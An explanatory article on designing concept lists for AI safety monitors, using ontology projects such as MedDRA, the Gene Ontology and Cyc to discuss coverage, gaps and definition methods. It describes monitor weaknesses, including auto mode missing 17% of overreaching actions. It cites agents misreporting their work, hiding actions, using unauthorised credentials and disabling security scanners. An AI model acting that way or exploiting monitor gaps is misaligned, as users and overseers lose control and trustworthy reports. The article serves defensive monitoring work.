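# Writing concept lists for AI safety monitors: what large ontology projects show about coverage, agreement, drift and cost

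## What a monitor's concept list is, and which earlier projects built similar lists

An AI monitor is a system that watches an AI model and raises an alarm when the model, or the person using it, does something the monitor's owner wants to know about. Companies use monitors on chatbots, to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, and on coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a programmer. An alarm may block an action, end a conversation or send the case to a human reviewer. Someone has to decide beforehand what should raise an alarm, often by writing a concept list, which is a list of named concepts such as "makes a threat" or "hides an action from the user".

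Drug regulators, hospitals, geneticists and linguists have kept lists of this kind for decades. They have published a good deal about what went wrong, including cases that fitted no entry, experts who chose different entries for the same case, and entries whose meaning changed. Monitors for AI agents have existed for only a few years, so most of the long-run evidence about such lists comes from the older projects.

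### The concept, the rule and the detector

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In auto mode, a monitor makes these decisions instead of the user. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It is a convenient example because its parts are easy to tell apart.

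The concept list names more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as "Data Exfiltration" and "Production Deploy". Each has a written rule for deciding whether it applies, and some general rules apply to them all. One general rule is to judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the contents of the script count. Another concerns what a user has authorised. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The detector is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to block.

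People often confuse the three, and then look for the fault in the wrong place when a monitor fails. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the monitor let 17% of them through. That sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector had correctly identified the dangerous act, such as a force-push (overwriting the shared history of a project), but had then mistaken something the user said for permission. A longer concept list would not have helped, because the dangerous act was already on it. The error was in applying the rule about consent, and Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

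The rule and the detector can also be separate pieces of software. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) wrote their policy on hacking as a fixed graph of questions. A language model works through the questions for each chunk of a recorded conversation. If an answer is unclear, the model moves to a more specific question or follows both branches, and it labels the chunk harmful or harmless only if every branch it follows leads to the same label. The detector is a much smaller classifier, with about 350,000 adjustable parameters, that is trained on these labels and never receives the questions. If the developers rewrote a question without retraining the detector, it would still apply the old policy.

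### Three ways to give a concept to a monitor

The most direct way to monitor for a concept is to write it down and have a language model read it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two models built for this, which take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. UC San Diego's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers, gives a policy with only one substantive sentence, which makes any request for credentials or secret keys a violation. The monitor's owner can change what it flags by editing that sentence, without retraining the model.

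The older way to define what a monitor should catch is to train it on labelled examples. For its earlier moderation classifiers, OpenAI labelled thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy and trained a classifier on them. The classifier never receives the policy itself and learns the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy requires retraining the classifier.

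A probe learns from labelled examples too, but its input is different. It reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the model and recorded, at one of its middle layers, a list of numbers *x*ⱼ for each token (a word or part of a word). In the simplest kind of probe, training then finds a set of weights *w* and an offset *b*, and the probe scores a prompt of *n* tokens as

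score = σ( *b* + (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model carry on. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for ordinary users, though with more elaborate designs than this one. Those probes cover a single broad category. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, trained a detector for many narrow named concepts, "making a threat" among them.

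Developers can use these forms in sequence. In Alfano and colleagues' system, a language model produces labels from written questions, and those labels are used to train a probe. The policy's wording therefore affects the alarms only through the labels, and the probe is trained on the labelling model's mistakes as if they were part of the policy.

### Ontologies, coding and fixed lists

A concept list may be only a set of names. An ontology also defines the concepts and states the relations between them, most often "is a kind of". Those relations form a hierarchy, with broad concepts above narrow ones. *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology* (Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis, 2018) gives an example from biology. A "protein tyrosine kinase" is a kind of "protein kinase", so a gene that a curator has marked with the narrower term also counts under the broader one. A concept may sit directly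 under several broader ones. For a monitor, the hierarchy makes searching easier. If "deletes a remote branch" is a kind of "destroys data", a reviewer who searches for all destruction of data also finds the deleted branches.

Coding here means assigning a listed concept to a particular case, not programming, even when the case comes from a coding agent. Jacobson and colleagues distinguish the Gene Ontology from the annotations that connect genes to it, because either can change without the other.

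For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer had visibly corrected or objected to the agent. To build the list of failures, two researchers independently described 100 episodes in their own words, reconciled their descriptions, and revised the categories over further rounds. They ended with seven forms of failure and an "other" category. A language model then labeled the episodes, with more than one category allowed per episode. It labeled 38% as violating an explicit instruction, 23% as misreporting the agent's own work, and only 0.34% as "other".

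Who may change a list matters as much as what is on it. Auto mode's list is open because Anthropic lets an organisation add its own rules in ordinary prose or replace most of the built-in ones. A fixed list changes only by official release, and users may not extend it.

### Five earlier projects

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 in an attempt to give computers common sense. They wanted it to include knowledge too obvious to print, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that it held about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions. By 2017 its vocabulary had grown to roughly 1.5 million terms.

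The Gene Ontology describes the biological processes that genes take part in, the functions of the molecules they produce, and where in the cell those molecules act. Curators of the fruit fly, mouse and yeast databases founded it in 1998 so that researchers could search findings about genes across species. Jacobson and colleagues counted more than 40,000 concepts in it in 2018, and it is still about that size.

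SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for clinical records, designed so that different hospitals' software records the same condition in the same way. American pathologists and Britain's National Health Service created it in 2002 by merging their terminologies, and it now has more than 350,000 concepts covering diagnoses, findings and procedures.

WordNet groups English words by sense. The psychologist George Miller started it at Princeton in 1985. It contains about 117,000 sets of synonyms, one for each sense, so "bank" the institution and "bank" the riverside are in different sets. Programs that process language have since used it to tell such senses apart.

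MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, is a vocabulary of drug side effects. Its maintenance organisation issued the first release in March 1999 on behalf of an international council that harmonises drug regulation (O’Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025, *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*). Version 26.1, from 2023, had 26,180 distinct medical concepts and about three times as many everyday wordings for them.

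All five projects are much larger than a monitor's list, which may have twenty or forty entries, so anyone applying their evidence on cost to a monitor needs to scale it down. Their evidence on disagreement over what an entry covers needs no such adjustment, because experts can dispute a definition in a list of any size.

### Why MedDRA is the closest precedent

MedDRA arranges its terms in five levels. The counts below are for version 26.1 and come mostly from the National Library of Medicine. The example follows one complaint up through the levels.

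| Level | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Level Term | 78,283 | Feeling queasy |
| Preferred Term | 26,180 | Nausea |
| High Level Term | 1,737 | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High Level Group Term | 337 | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System Organ Class | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |

When a patient on a new drug reports feeling queasy, a coder picks the Lowest Level Term closest to the patient's words. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for this term as a numeric code rather than a name. Each term is already linked to the levels above it, so software fills in the rest. Australia's regulator, the TGA, describes each event in its public database by the Preferred Term, so a search for nausea there will find the report whatever words the patient used.

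The terms for some harms are spread across several branches of the MedDRA hierarchy. For these, MedDRA supplies Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are predefined groups of Preferred Terms that bear on one medical question. Safety reviewers used the query for blood clots to look for a rare clotting disorder after certain COVID-19 vaccines. Some queries have a narrow and a broad version. The broad version misses fewer relevant cases but returns more irrelevant ones, and every monitor's owner faces the same trade-off.

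Unlike the other four projects, MedDRA is required by law for some purposes. The FDA (2017) stated that it requires MedDRA for coding adverse events in the studies that companies submit. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) obliged regulators and drug companies to use it for classifying, retrieving and exchanging safety information, and to check how people were using the terms, either systematically or by regular random evaluation. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), has applied since 12 February 2026 and keeps those duties. A company that finds no suitable term may not invent one, but must ask the international council to add one and tell the European Medicines Agency that it has asked.

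MedDRA is thus a fixed list in the full sense, so its users must wait for a release to get new terms. O'Hare and colleagues report that the version released on 1 March 2020 had no term for COVID-19, and that a special release in April added 68 new terms. SNOMED CT also has official standing in some health systems, but for recording care. SNOMED International's *2026 SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package PRODUCTION release available* (2026) announced the latest official map between the two vocabularies, which helps people carry information from clinical records into safety reporting.

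MedDRA does for drugs much of what a concept list does for AI agents, because it fixes the terms that people across many organisations use to report harms and later search for them. However, a report reaches a MedDRA coder because a patient, doctor or company already suspected a problem, whereas an AI monitor has to find bad sessions in ordinary traffic by itself. MedDRA's history is therefore good evidence about lists and the rules for applying them, but very weak evidence about detectors.

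### A running example

The following company is invented, and so are its numbers. It lets coding agents work on its software, and they run 100,000 sessions a month. Its safety team has drafted a list of 40 concepts to monitor, at this stage only names with a sentence of explanation each, with no hierarchy and no detectors. Three of the 40 read:

| Concept | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Hides an action from the user | The agent does something that affects the user's work and leaves it out of its report |
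| Uses a credential it was not given | The agent finds a password or key and uses it without the user's permission |
| Claims a test passed that it did not run | The agent reports a successful test with no matching command in the session |

One session in 1,000 contains a listed behaviour, or about 100 of the 100,000 sessions each month. If each of those 100 sessions involved a single concept, and was equally likely to involve any of the 40 concepts on the list, each concept would appear two or three times a month on average, and about three would not appear in a given month by chance alone. Real behaviour is much less even, so the team should expect some concepts to go unseen for a long time. At first, it will have no way of knowing whether the behaviour is absent or the detector is missing it.

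The volume is realistic for a firm with a few hundred heavy users. One developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* had started 2,425 sessions since December. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and its meaning depends on what the company chose to list. Tang and colleagues found nearly 0.8 episodes of friction per session, but about 90% of these took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage to a system. The invented company leaves ordinary friction off its list and includes only conduct it would want a person to look at. Alarms can be much more common than listed conduct. The same developer's team found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, which is 100 times the invented company's rate of listed conduct.

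## Deciding what goes on the list and estimating what it misses

Suppose the invented company's safety team wrote its 40 concepts in an afternoon, from what its members remembered of past problems. To find out what the list misses, the team can run a coverage audit, which means collecting real cases, trying to code each one with the list, and counting the cases that no entry fits. Medical researchers have published dozens of these audits, and the results depend heavily on where the auditors got their cases and what they accepted as a match.

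### Start with the decisions

Whether a list is complete depends on its purpose, so the team should begin by writing down the decisions the monitor must support. The invented company must decide whether to stop a session while it is running and whether to have a person read it afterwards. A concept belongs on the list if its presence would change one of those decisions. Clumsy code is common and annoying, but it would change neither decision, so it stays off the list.

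The team also has to decide what counts as an incident. An agent might try a password it found and fail to log in, causing no harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened and others don't. Two teams using different definitions would collect different cases from the same sessions. The team must also choose whether to sort incidents by what happened or by why it happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts lists of both kinds. The invented company's list names actions because a reviewer deciding whether to stop a session mainly needs to know what the agent did.

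An audit can report a large gap where none exists if the list's purpose isn't stated. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked a list of security risks in software built on language models against public records. Practitioners in the OWASP security community choose and rank these risks by vote. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate entries and placed 2,394 of them, more than a third, outside all 20. The unmatched incidents included facial recognition systems that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. OWASP never meant this list to cover these real harms, which are not weaknesses in a language model.

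### Where the cases come from

The invented company's best source of cases is a random sample of its own sessions. Past alarms are easier to collect, but they contain only what the existing detectors already catch. If one session in 1,000 contains an incident, people would have to read 10,000 random sessions to find about ten. To reduce the reading, a language model can first screen sessions with a deliberately loose question, such as whether the agent did anything its user might object to. People then read the sessions the model flags and a random sample of the rest.

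Public incident reports can cover some threats that a single company has not encountered, but they lag behind new ones. OWASP's practitioners ranked "persistent memory poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers between sessions, fourth of the 20 candidates. It ranked sixteenth in the incident record because hardly anyone had reported a case yet. Practitioners ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, first, but it ranked twelfth in the record. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers actively defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and appear in incident databases.

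Frequency alone is therefore a poor test of whether a concept belongs on the list. OWASP's final ranking gave the expert vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. A monitor's owner can similarly reserve some entries for conduct that experts expect but nobody has recorded. One drawback is that these entries will start with no coded cases.

The cases also must not have been used to build the list. Palmer and Sporleder (2010), in *Evaluating FrameNet-style semantic parsing*, checked the coverage of FrameNet, a database of English word senses, on three sets of texts. They found no missing senses in two of the sets, because FrameNet's own staff had annotated those texts and added every sense they met. In the third, a Sherlock Holmes story that was new to the project, FrameNet had no entry for 15% of the word uses that annotators tried to code.

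### Counting full, partial and missing matches

Once it has the cases, the team codes each one and grades the fit. Medical auditors often use a scale with several degrees, because the closest entry may be broader or narrower than the case. Applied to the invented company's list, the grades look like this:

| Grade | What the agent did | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Reported that the tests passed without running any | Claims a test passed that it did not run |
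| Entry too broad | Deleted a backup and left this out of its report | Hides an action from the user |
| Entry too narrow | Reported a successful software release that never took place | Claims a test passed that it did not run |
| No match | Switched off a security scanner so that its change would go through | None |
| Cannot tell | Opened a file of passwords, after which the log breaks off | Unknown |

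If an entry only partly matches a case because it is too broad, the monitor will probably still raise an alarm, but the reviewer will not learn from it that a backup is gone. If the entry is too narrow, a detector that follows the rule closely will miss the case.

An entry that is too broad can still do harm when people read only the totals. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The first report of the trial called the drug "generally well tolerated", but the trial's tables showed an excess of "emotional lability". The US Food and Drug Administration and independent experts later found that the coders had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies. In a coverage audit, those cases could have been counted as partial matches.

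Coders must also be able to answer "no match". Lambros and Wilson tested one classifier that never gave this answer, although about 38% of the incidents checked by a human reviewer lay outside the list. An audit based on that classifier would have reported complete coverage for any list. A newer model recognised about half of the out-of-scope incidents. Low counts for "other" raise the same doubt. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a language model put 0.34% of coding-agent failures in that category. The categories may be very good, or the model may fail to use "other" when it should. People have to recheck a sample to find out which.

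Incidents with too little information to classify need to be counted separately from gaps in the list. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents in which AI had harmed or endangered children. In 112 of them (8.4%), the reports had too little detail to support one of the harm categories, so the researchers kept these incidents in the collection but left them out of the counts for that category. A team that treated such incidents as gaps would write new entries for events it did not understand, when it needs better logs.

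### What audits of the older lists found

Schroll and colleagues describe two early tests of MedDRA, the drug side-effect vocabulary, that drew their cases from different sources. In 1996 Brown and colleagues took a product from each main drug class in Britain's standard prescribing guide, collected the medical terms from its data sheet, and looked for them in MedDRA. They found an identical or acceptable match for 90% of the side effects. The next year they coded descriptions of adverse events from a clinical trial, as worded in the original records, with both MedDRA and an older dictionary, COSTART. MedDRA matched 90% of the descriptions and COSTART 62%.

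The comparison favoured MedDRA from the start, because its developers had imported all of COSTART into it. It is also unclear what the 90% in the second test means, because the review's table describes the matches as exact, while its text describes them as exact or acceptable. An audit can avoid this ambiguity by reporting exact and acceptable matches separately.

SNOMED CT, the vocabulary for clinical records, has had far more audits. Khorrami, Ahmadi and Sheikhtaheri, in *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Content Coverage*, found 62 published between 2002 and 2017. About half dealt with diagnoses and problem lists, three quarters came from the United States, and 39% did not clearly state which version they had tested. A coverage figure without a version number is little use for a list that changes twice a year, and a monitor's list may change more often.

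Coverage also varies a great deal with the kind of case. An audit titled *SNOMED CT* (2006) found matches for 63.8% of the items in a template for a general medical evaluation. The rate was 92.4% for items from the physical examination and 29.3% for items from the patient's history. The invented company should likewise report coverage separately for, say, sessions that access databases and sessions that only edit documentation.

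Three more audits graded their matches in enough detail to compare. *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology* tested SNOMED CT on terms that Thai primary care staff use often. *Expressiveness of an International Semantic Standard for Wound Care* tested it on 268 items for documenting leg ulcers. *How to design a registry for undiagnosed patients* tested several lists on the same 80 medical terms, including the Human Phenotype Ontology, which describes signs of disease, and LOINC, which is mainly for laboratory tests and measurements.

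| List | Cases | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Thai primary care terms | 85.5% | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| SNOMED CT | Leg ulcer items | 67.2% | 11.9% | 20.9% |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | 80 terms for undiagnosed patients | 73% | 19% | 9% |
| LOINC | The same 80 terms | 31% | 41% | 21% |

The third row adds up to slightly over 100% because of rounding. LOINC could express another 8% of the terms only as an exact measurement. LOINC's coverage is 31% or 72%, depending on whether partial matches count. SNOMED CT coded 98% of the same 80 terms correctly, so the low figure comes from using LOINC outside its purpose. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* reports that SNOMED CT could represent 81% of the concepts tested, but warns that this headline figure also includes partial matches, namely broader,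 narrower and inexact ones.

Lists for AI incidents are younger, and their gaps can be larger. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) extended an earlier classification of what organisations do after an AI incident from 23 subcategories to 32. The researchers then coded the responses recorded in three incident databases, and the nine new subcategories received between 37% and 42% of the labels. Coders using only the earlier list would have put some of those responses under neighbouring entries, so its true gap was probably smaller than those figures. Still, the share is too large for the earlier list to have been missing only rare cases.

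### Entries with too few coded cases

An entry that counts as covered in an audit is still useless if nobody has collected examples of it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, FrameNet had the right entry and examples of it for 52% of the word uses. For another 33%, it had the entry but no examples. Palmer and Sporleder tested a program that learns from FrameNet's examples to choose the sense of each word in the story. It chose correctly 47% of the time. In 5% of cases, it had seen examples of the right sense and still chose wrongly. In the other 48%, FrameNet lacked the right entry or examples of it, so a better learning method would have improved the results very little.

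FrameNet has since grown without closing this gap. The release that Palmer and Sporleder tested had 10,191 pairings of a word with a sense, and 34% of them had no examples. *Annotating FrameNet via Structure-Conditioned Language Generation* (2024) reports 13,640 pairings, 38% of them without examples. Writing a new entry takes less time than finding and annotating sentences for it.

Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, measured how a list in this state affects the people who rely on it. Biologists often compare sick and healthy tissue and find a few hundred genes whose activity differs. They interpret these genes by running an enrichment analysis. For each term in the Gene Ontology, a program counts how many of these genes curators have marked with the term and checks whether the count is higher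 than expected by chance. If curators have marked very few genes with a term, the analysis is unlikely to detect it.

Between 2004 and 2015 the Gene Ontology grew from 16,139 terms to 40,810. Annotations for human genes grew faster, from 19,616 to 109,162, but unevenly. By 2015, 16% of protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations, and about a third of protein-coding genes had none. (These counts exclude annotations that software assigned without a curator's judgement.) Tomczak and colleagues think the unevenness partly reinforces itself, because researchers tend to follow up the well-annotated genes that an enrichment analysis points to, and their papers then give curators more to annotate. The same can happen with a monitor. Alarms for a familiar concept lead to reviews, which produce coded cases that improve the detector for that concept but not the detectors for the rest of the list.

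To see how much this mattered, they took gene lists from 104 analyses of 92 diseases, drawn from more than 23,000 human samples, and ran the enrichment analysis again with each year's version of the ontology and of the annotations. The gene lists stayed the same throughout. For each disease they compared the resulting set of significant terms, *A*, with the set from March 2015, *B*, using the Jaccard index:

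*J* = (number of terms in both *A* and *B*) / (number of terms in either).

The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. With recent annotations and the 2004 ontology, the median was 0.27. With a recent ontology and any version of the annotations up to 2010, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.10. Old annotations therefore distorted the results more than an old ontology did.

The response to interferon-gamma is one example. Scientists have known since 1981 that the body produces this protein when it fights influenza, but the Gene Ontology had no term for the response until March 2008. Up to 2011, curators had marked only 15 human genes with the term, and only two of those were among the 967 genes in the influenza list. In the 2012 version the number rose to 87, and the response became statistically significant for the first time. Tomczak and colleagues connect the rise to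 the 2009 swine flu pandemic, after which the yearly number of influenza papers roughly doubled. A biologist who analysed the same influenza data in 2010 would have missed the response, even though the ontology already had a term for it.

Some of the low overlap reflects the choice of measure. The Jaccard index counts a close relative of the new term as a mismatch when an old version returns it. Earlier studies, over shorter periods, had found enrichment results fairly stable. More coded cases do not guarantee detection. The term "cell cycle" had 386 human genes in 2004, and disturbed cell division is central to cancer, yet the term was not significant for either of the two cancers studied until 2008. The influenza result is harder to explain away, because the biology was already settled and the term went undetected until the annotations were added.

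The invented company can guard against this by recording the number of coded cases next to each entry. A classifier trained on examples cannot learn much from two cases of "Uses a credential it was not given". A language model that reads a written rule may do well without any cases, but the team needs some to measure how well it does.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes measuring this problem with a single number, the chance that the next case belongs to a type with fewer than some minimum number of examples. The team sets that minimum based on how many examples its detectors need.

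### Noticing a gap and filling it

The Gene Ontology began in 1998 but lacked the interferon-gamma term for about ten years, even though biologists already knew about what it describes. After adding the term, curators took another four years to mark enough genes with it. Measuring these two delays separately helps because a team shortens them by different means.

The maintainers of MedDRA had almost no trouble noticing that it lacked terms for COVID-19, because the disease was so widely discussed, but adding them was harder. MedDRA's English releases come out on 1 March and 1 September, after medical officers have reviewed each change request. O'Hare and colleagues report that the maintainers announced a special release of 68 COVID-19 terms on 10 April 2020 and issued it on 19 April. That was seven weeks after the regular March release, which had no COVID-19 terms, and more than four months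 before the next regular release.

Safety reviewers needed a Standardised MedDRA Query as well as the terms, to give them a standard way to find all the relevant reports. The query for COVID-19 came with the September release, which also added more than 60 further COVID-19 terms. The maintainers reviewed the vocabulary for vaccine side effects before the vaccines arrived, but the resulting changes appeared in March 2021, about three months after vaccination began.

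Users then had to adopt the new terms, because a hospital or regulator cannot code cases with a term that is missing from its software. O'Hare and colleagues, who work for MedDRA's maintenance organisation, count the special release as a success but report that some national authorities adopted it late because of local approval procedures and uneven readiness. Younus and van Hunsel (2026), in *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation*, also describe coordination between regions as a constraint on adoption.

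An AI monitor's owner will usually have the opposite difficulty, because nobody declares an emergency when a coding agent begins switching off security scanners. The logs may contain dozens of cases before a reviewer sees one. The invented company could record three dates for each new concept: the earliest session found by searching the old logs, the day a reviewer first reported that no entry fitted, and the day a working detector went live. Regularly reading randomly chosen sessions shortens the time between the first two dates, which is the delay in noticing the gap. The time between the second and third dates is the delay in filling it, which depends more on having agreed beforehand who may approve an urgent addition and how quickly everyone must install it.

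### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

An audit counts the gaps that turned up in the sample. Some types of incident will not have turned up at all, and a statistical method from the 1950s gives an estimate of how often they will. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ *f*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the number of cases so far and *f*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If the invented company codes 500 incidents and finds 20 types that occur only once, the estimate is 20/500, or 4%. At 100 incidents a month, it should expect about four a month of a kind it has never met.

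The estimate works because the next incident, if it comes from the same source as the 500, is in much the same position as one pulled out of them at random. When one is pulled out, there is a 20 in 500 chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 499, because 20 of the incidents are the only ones of their type.

The same method gives a version of the number that *Blind-Spot Mass* proposes. Suppose that, besides the 20 types seen once, 12 types appeared twice and 8 appeared three times. Those 40 types account for 20 + 24 + 24 = 68 of the 500 incidents. If the team removes one incident at random, there is a 68 in 500 chance, or about 14%, that fewer than three others of its type remain. So the next incident has roughly a 14% chance of belonging to a type the team has seen fewer than three times, including types it has never seen.

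The 4% is a share of incidents, not of sessions, and it doesn't measure severity, so the unseen types could be the worst ones. It also varies by chance. A second sample of 500 might have had 12 or 28 types seen once, which would give 2.4% or 5.6%. The 4% covers only types that have not yet appeared in the sample, a few of which may already be on the list because somebody foresaw them. It leaves out types that appeared in the sample but were not on the list. If 40 of the 500 incidents fitted no entry, the list missed 8% of the cases in the sample, and the team can now write entries for them.

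The estimate also depends on what the team counts as a type. Tang and colleagues sorted failures of coding agents into seven forms and a remainder. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, divided similar failures much more finely. Of the 5,001 real coding-agent sessions they started with, about 1,000 had low scores for success. A language model described what went wrong in those sessions, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 types. A team using seven broad forms would soon have seen them all and its estimate would drop to zero, while a team using 538 types would keep a high estimate for a long time because many of the types are bound to be rare.

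Li and colleagues tried to work out when a developer can stop testing. The ordinary Good-Turing estimate is unsafe for this because a team that checks it every week and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop in a week when it is low by chance. Their method computes an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains an unseen type of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the team checks it. To show with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a reliable label. A version that relied mostly on cheap automatic labels needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

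A 10% limit would be useless to the invented company, because only one session in 1,000 contains any incident. The company might want to show that fewer than one session in 10,000 contains an unseen type of incident. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of finding nothing new in 30,000 sessions would be about 5%, so the team would need at least that many sessions in a row with nothing new. That is nine days of its traffic, and the result holds only if someone or something examines every session properly.

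### Why a new model breaks the estimate

These estimates assume that future cases resemble past ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same estimate to facts in a model's training data, formally requires the cases to be independent draws from a single distribution. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians used the rare words in Shakespeare's works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them. His works are finished, so the source of the words cannot change. But a Good-Turing estimate from the drug reports of 2019, though sound for that year, would not have accounted for COVID-19.

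A team can correct for a change in the mix of tasks if it knows the size of the change and the agent stays the same. For example, if database work made up 10% of the sessions the team examined and will make up 30% next quarter, Li and colleagues' method can give each new type of failure in a database session three times the weight.

A new model changes what the agent does with each task. It may be able to delegate work to other agents and then misreport what they did, which the old model could not do. The old sessions contain no cases of that behaviour, so no weighting of those sessions can account for it. Li and colleagues write that if the chance of a new kind of failure may change arbitrarily from one case to the next, "the problem would be hopeless", because past cases carry no information about future ones. Replacing a model is less extreme, since a new version usually shares many behaviours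 with the old one, but nobody knows in advance how many.

The invented company's 4% figure therefore applies only to the model that produced the 500 incidents. When a new version arrives, the team can run it on a stored set of real tasks before release, classify what goes wrong, and restart the count of types seen only once.

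## Choosing between formal logic, written policy and labelled examples

After its audit, the invented company's safety team has a better list, but each entry is still a name with a one-sentence explanation. It is unclear, for example, whether "Claims a test passed that it did not run" covers an agent that ran the test, changed the code and then reported the earlier result, so someone has to decide.

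The team can define a concept with axioms, which are statements in formal logic that a computer can reason from. It can write a policy in ordinary prose and have a language model read it. Or it can label many cases and let a classifier learn the boundary from them. The choice affects who can check the definition, how fast the team can change it, and how often the detector is right.

### Writing a concept as an axiom

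Of the five earlier projects, Cyc relied most heavily on logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how it would state that people love their children:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ means "for any", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "it follows that". In plain words, a person who has a child loves that child.

In Cyc, the meaning of "loves" comes from all the axioms that mention it, not just this one. Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling, then combines axioms two at a time. A daughter is one's child and people love their children, so people love their daughters. According to other axioms, a first step is a significant accomplishment, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy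 people smile. After about half a dozen more steps, the program reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. These steps also explain the conclusion, and a person can check each one.

The conclusion that a parent loves their child is only very likely, since some parents don't. Cyc treats almost all its axioms as true by default and allows exceptions to them. At first each axiom had a numeric certainty. Lenat gave this up because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and rule writers were tempted to adjust the fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc instead collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and usually prefers the more specific ones. A monitor needs something similar, because a user's request to delete a particular file has to override a general rule against deleting files.

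Cyc's staff found axioms by reading random pieces of text and looking for what the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse because barns don't have heads. The staff wrote such facts down and generalised them as far as they could. Good generalisations greatly reduced the number of rules needed. Stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken about 100 million rules. Cyc instead used the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

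Cyc's first notation, a simple scheme of objects and their attributes, was awkward for statements about what people believe or want. Concepts for monitors run into the same problem, because "hides an action from the user" is partly about what the user believes. Lenat's team moved to a much richer logic, but general reasoning in it was too slow. The general theorem prover was meant to be the last resort for hard queries, but it timed out on more than a million in a row, and the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc came to depend on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at a particular kind of problem. A monitor that uses formal definitions could have the same trouble with speed, and a precise definition is of little use to it if the computer can't apply it in time.

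### Why Cyc gave up global consistency

Lenat's team at first removed as much context as it could from its assertions and put them all into one pool. In ordinary logic that is dangerous, because a single contradiction makes everything provable. Suppose the pool contains both *P* and "not *P*". From *P* it follows that "*P* or *q*" is true, where *q* is any statement, such as "the moon is made of cheese". But "not *P*" is in the pool too, so *q* must be true. Yuret (1997) points out in *Microtheories* that such a system can no longer separate true statements from false ones, which is the main job of a logic.

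Common sense is full of apparent contradictions. For example, you can usually see other people's noses, but not in total darkness. By 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and it had become steadily harder to fit each new one into a single consistent world. The team began to sort assertions into microtheories, which are groups of assertions that share a context and need to be consistent only within it.

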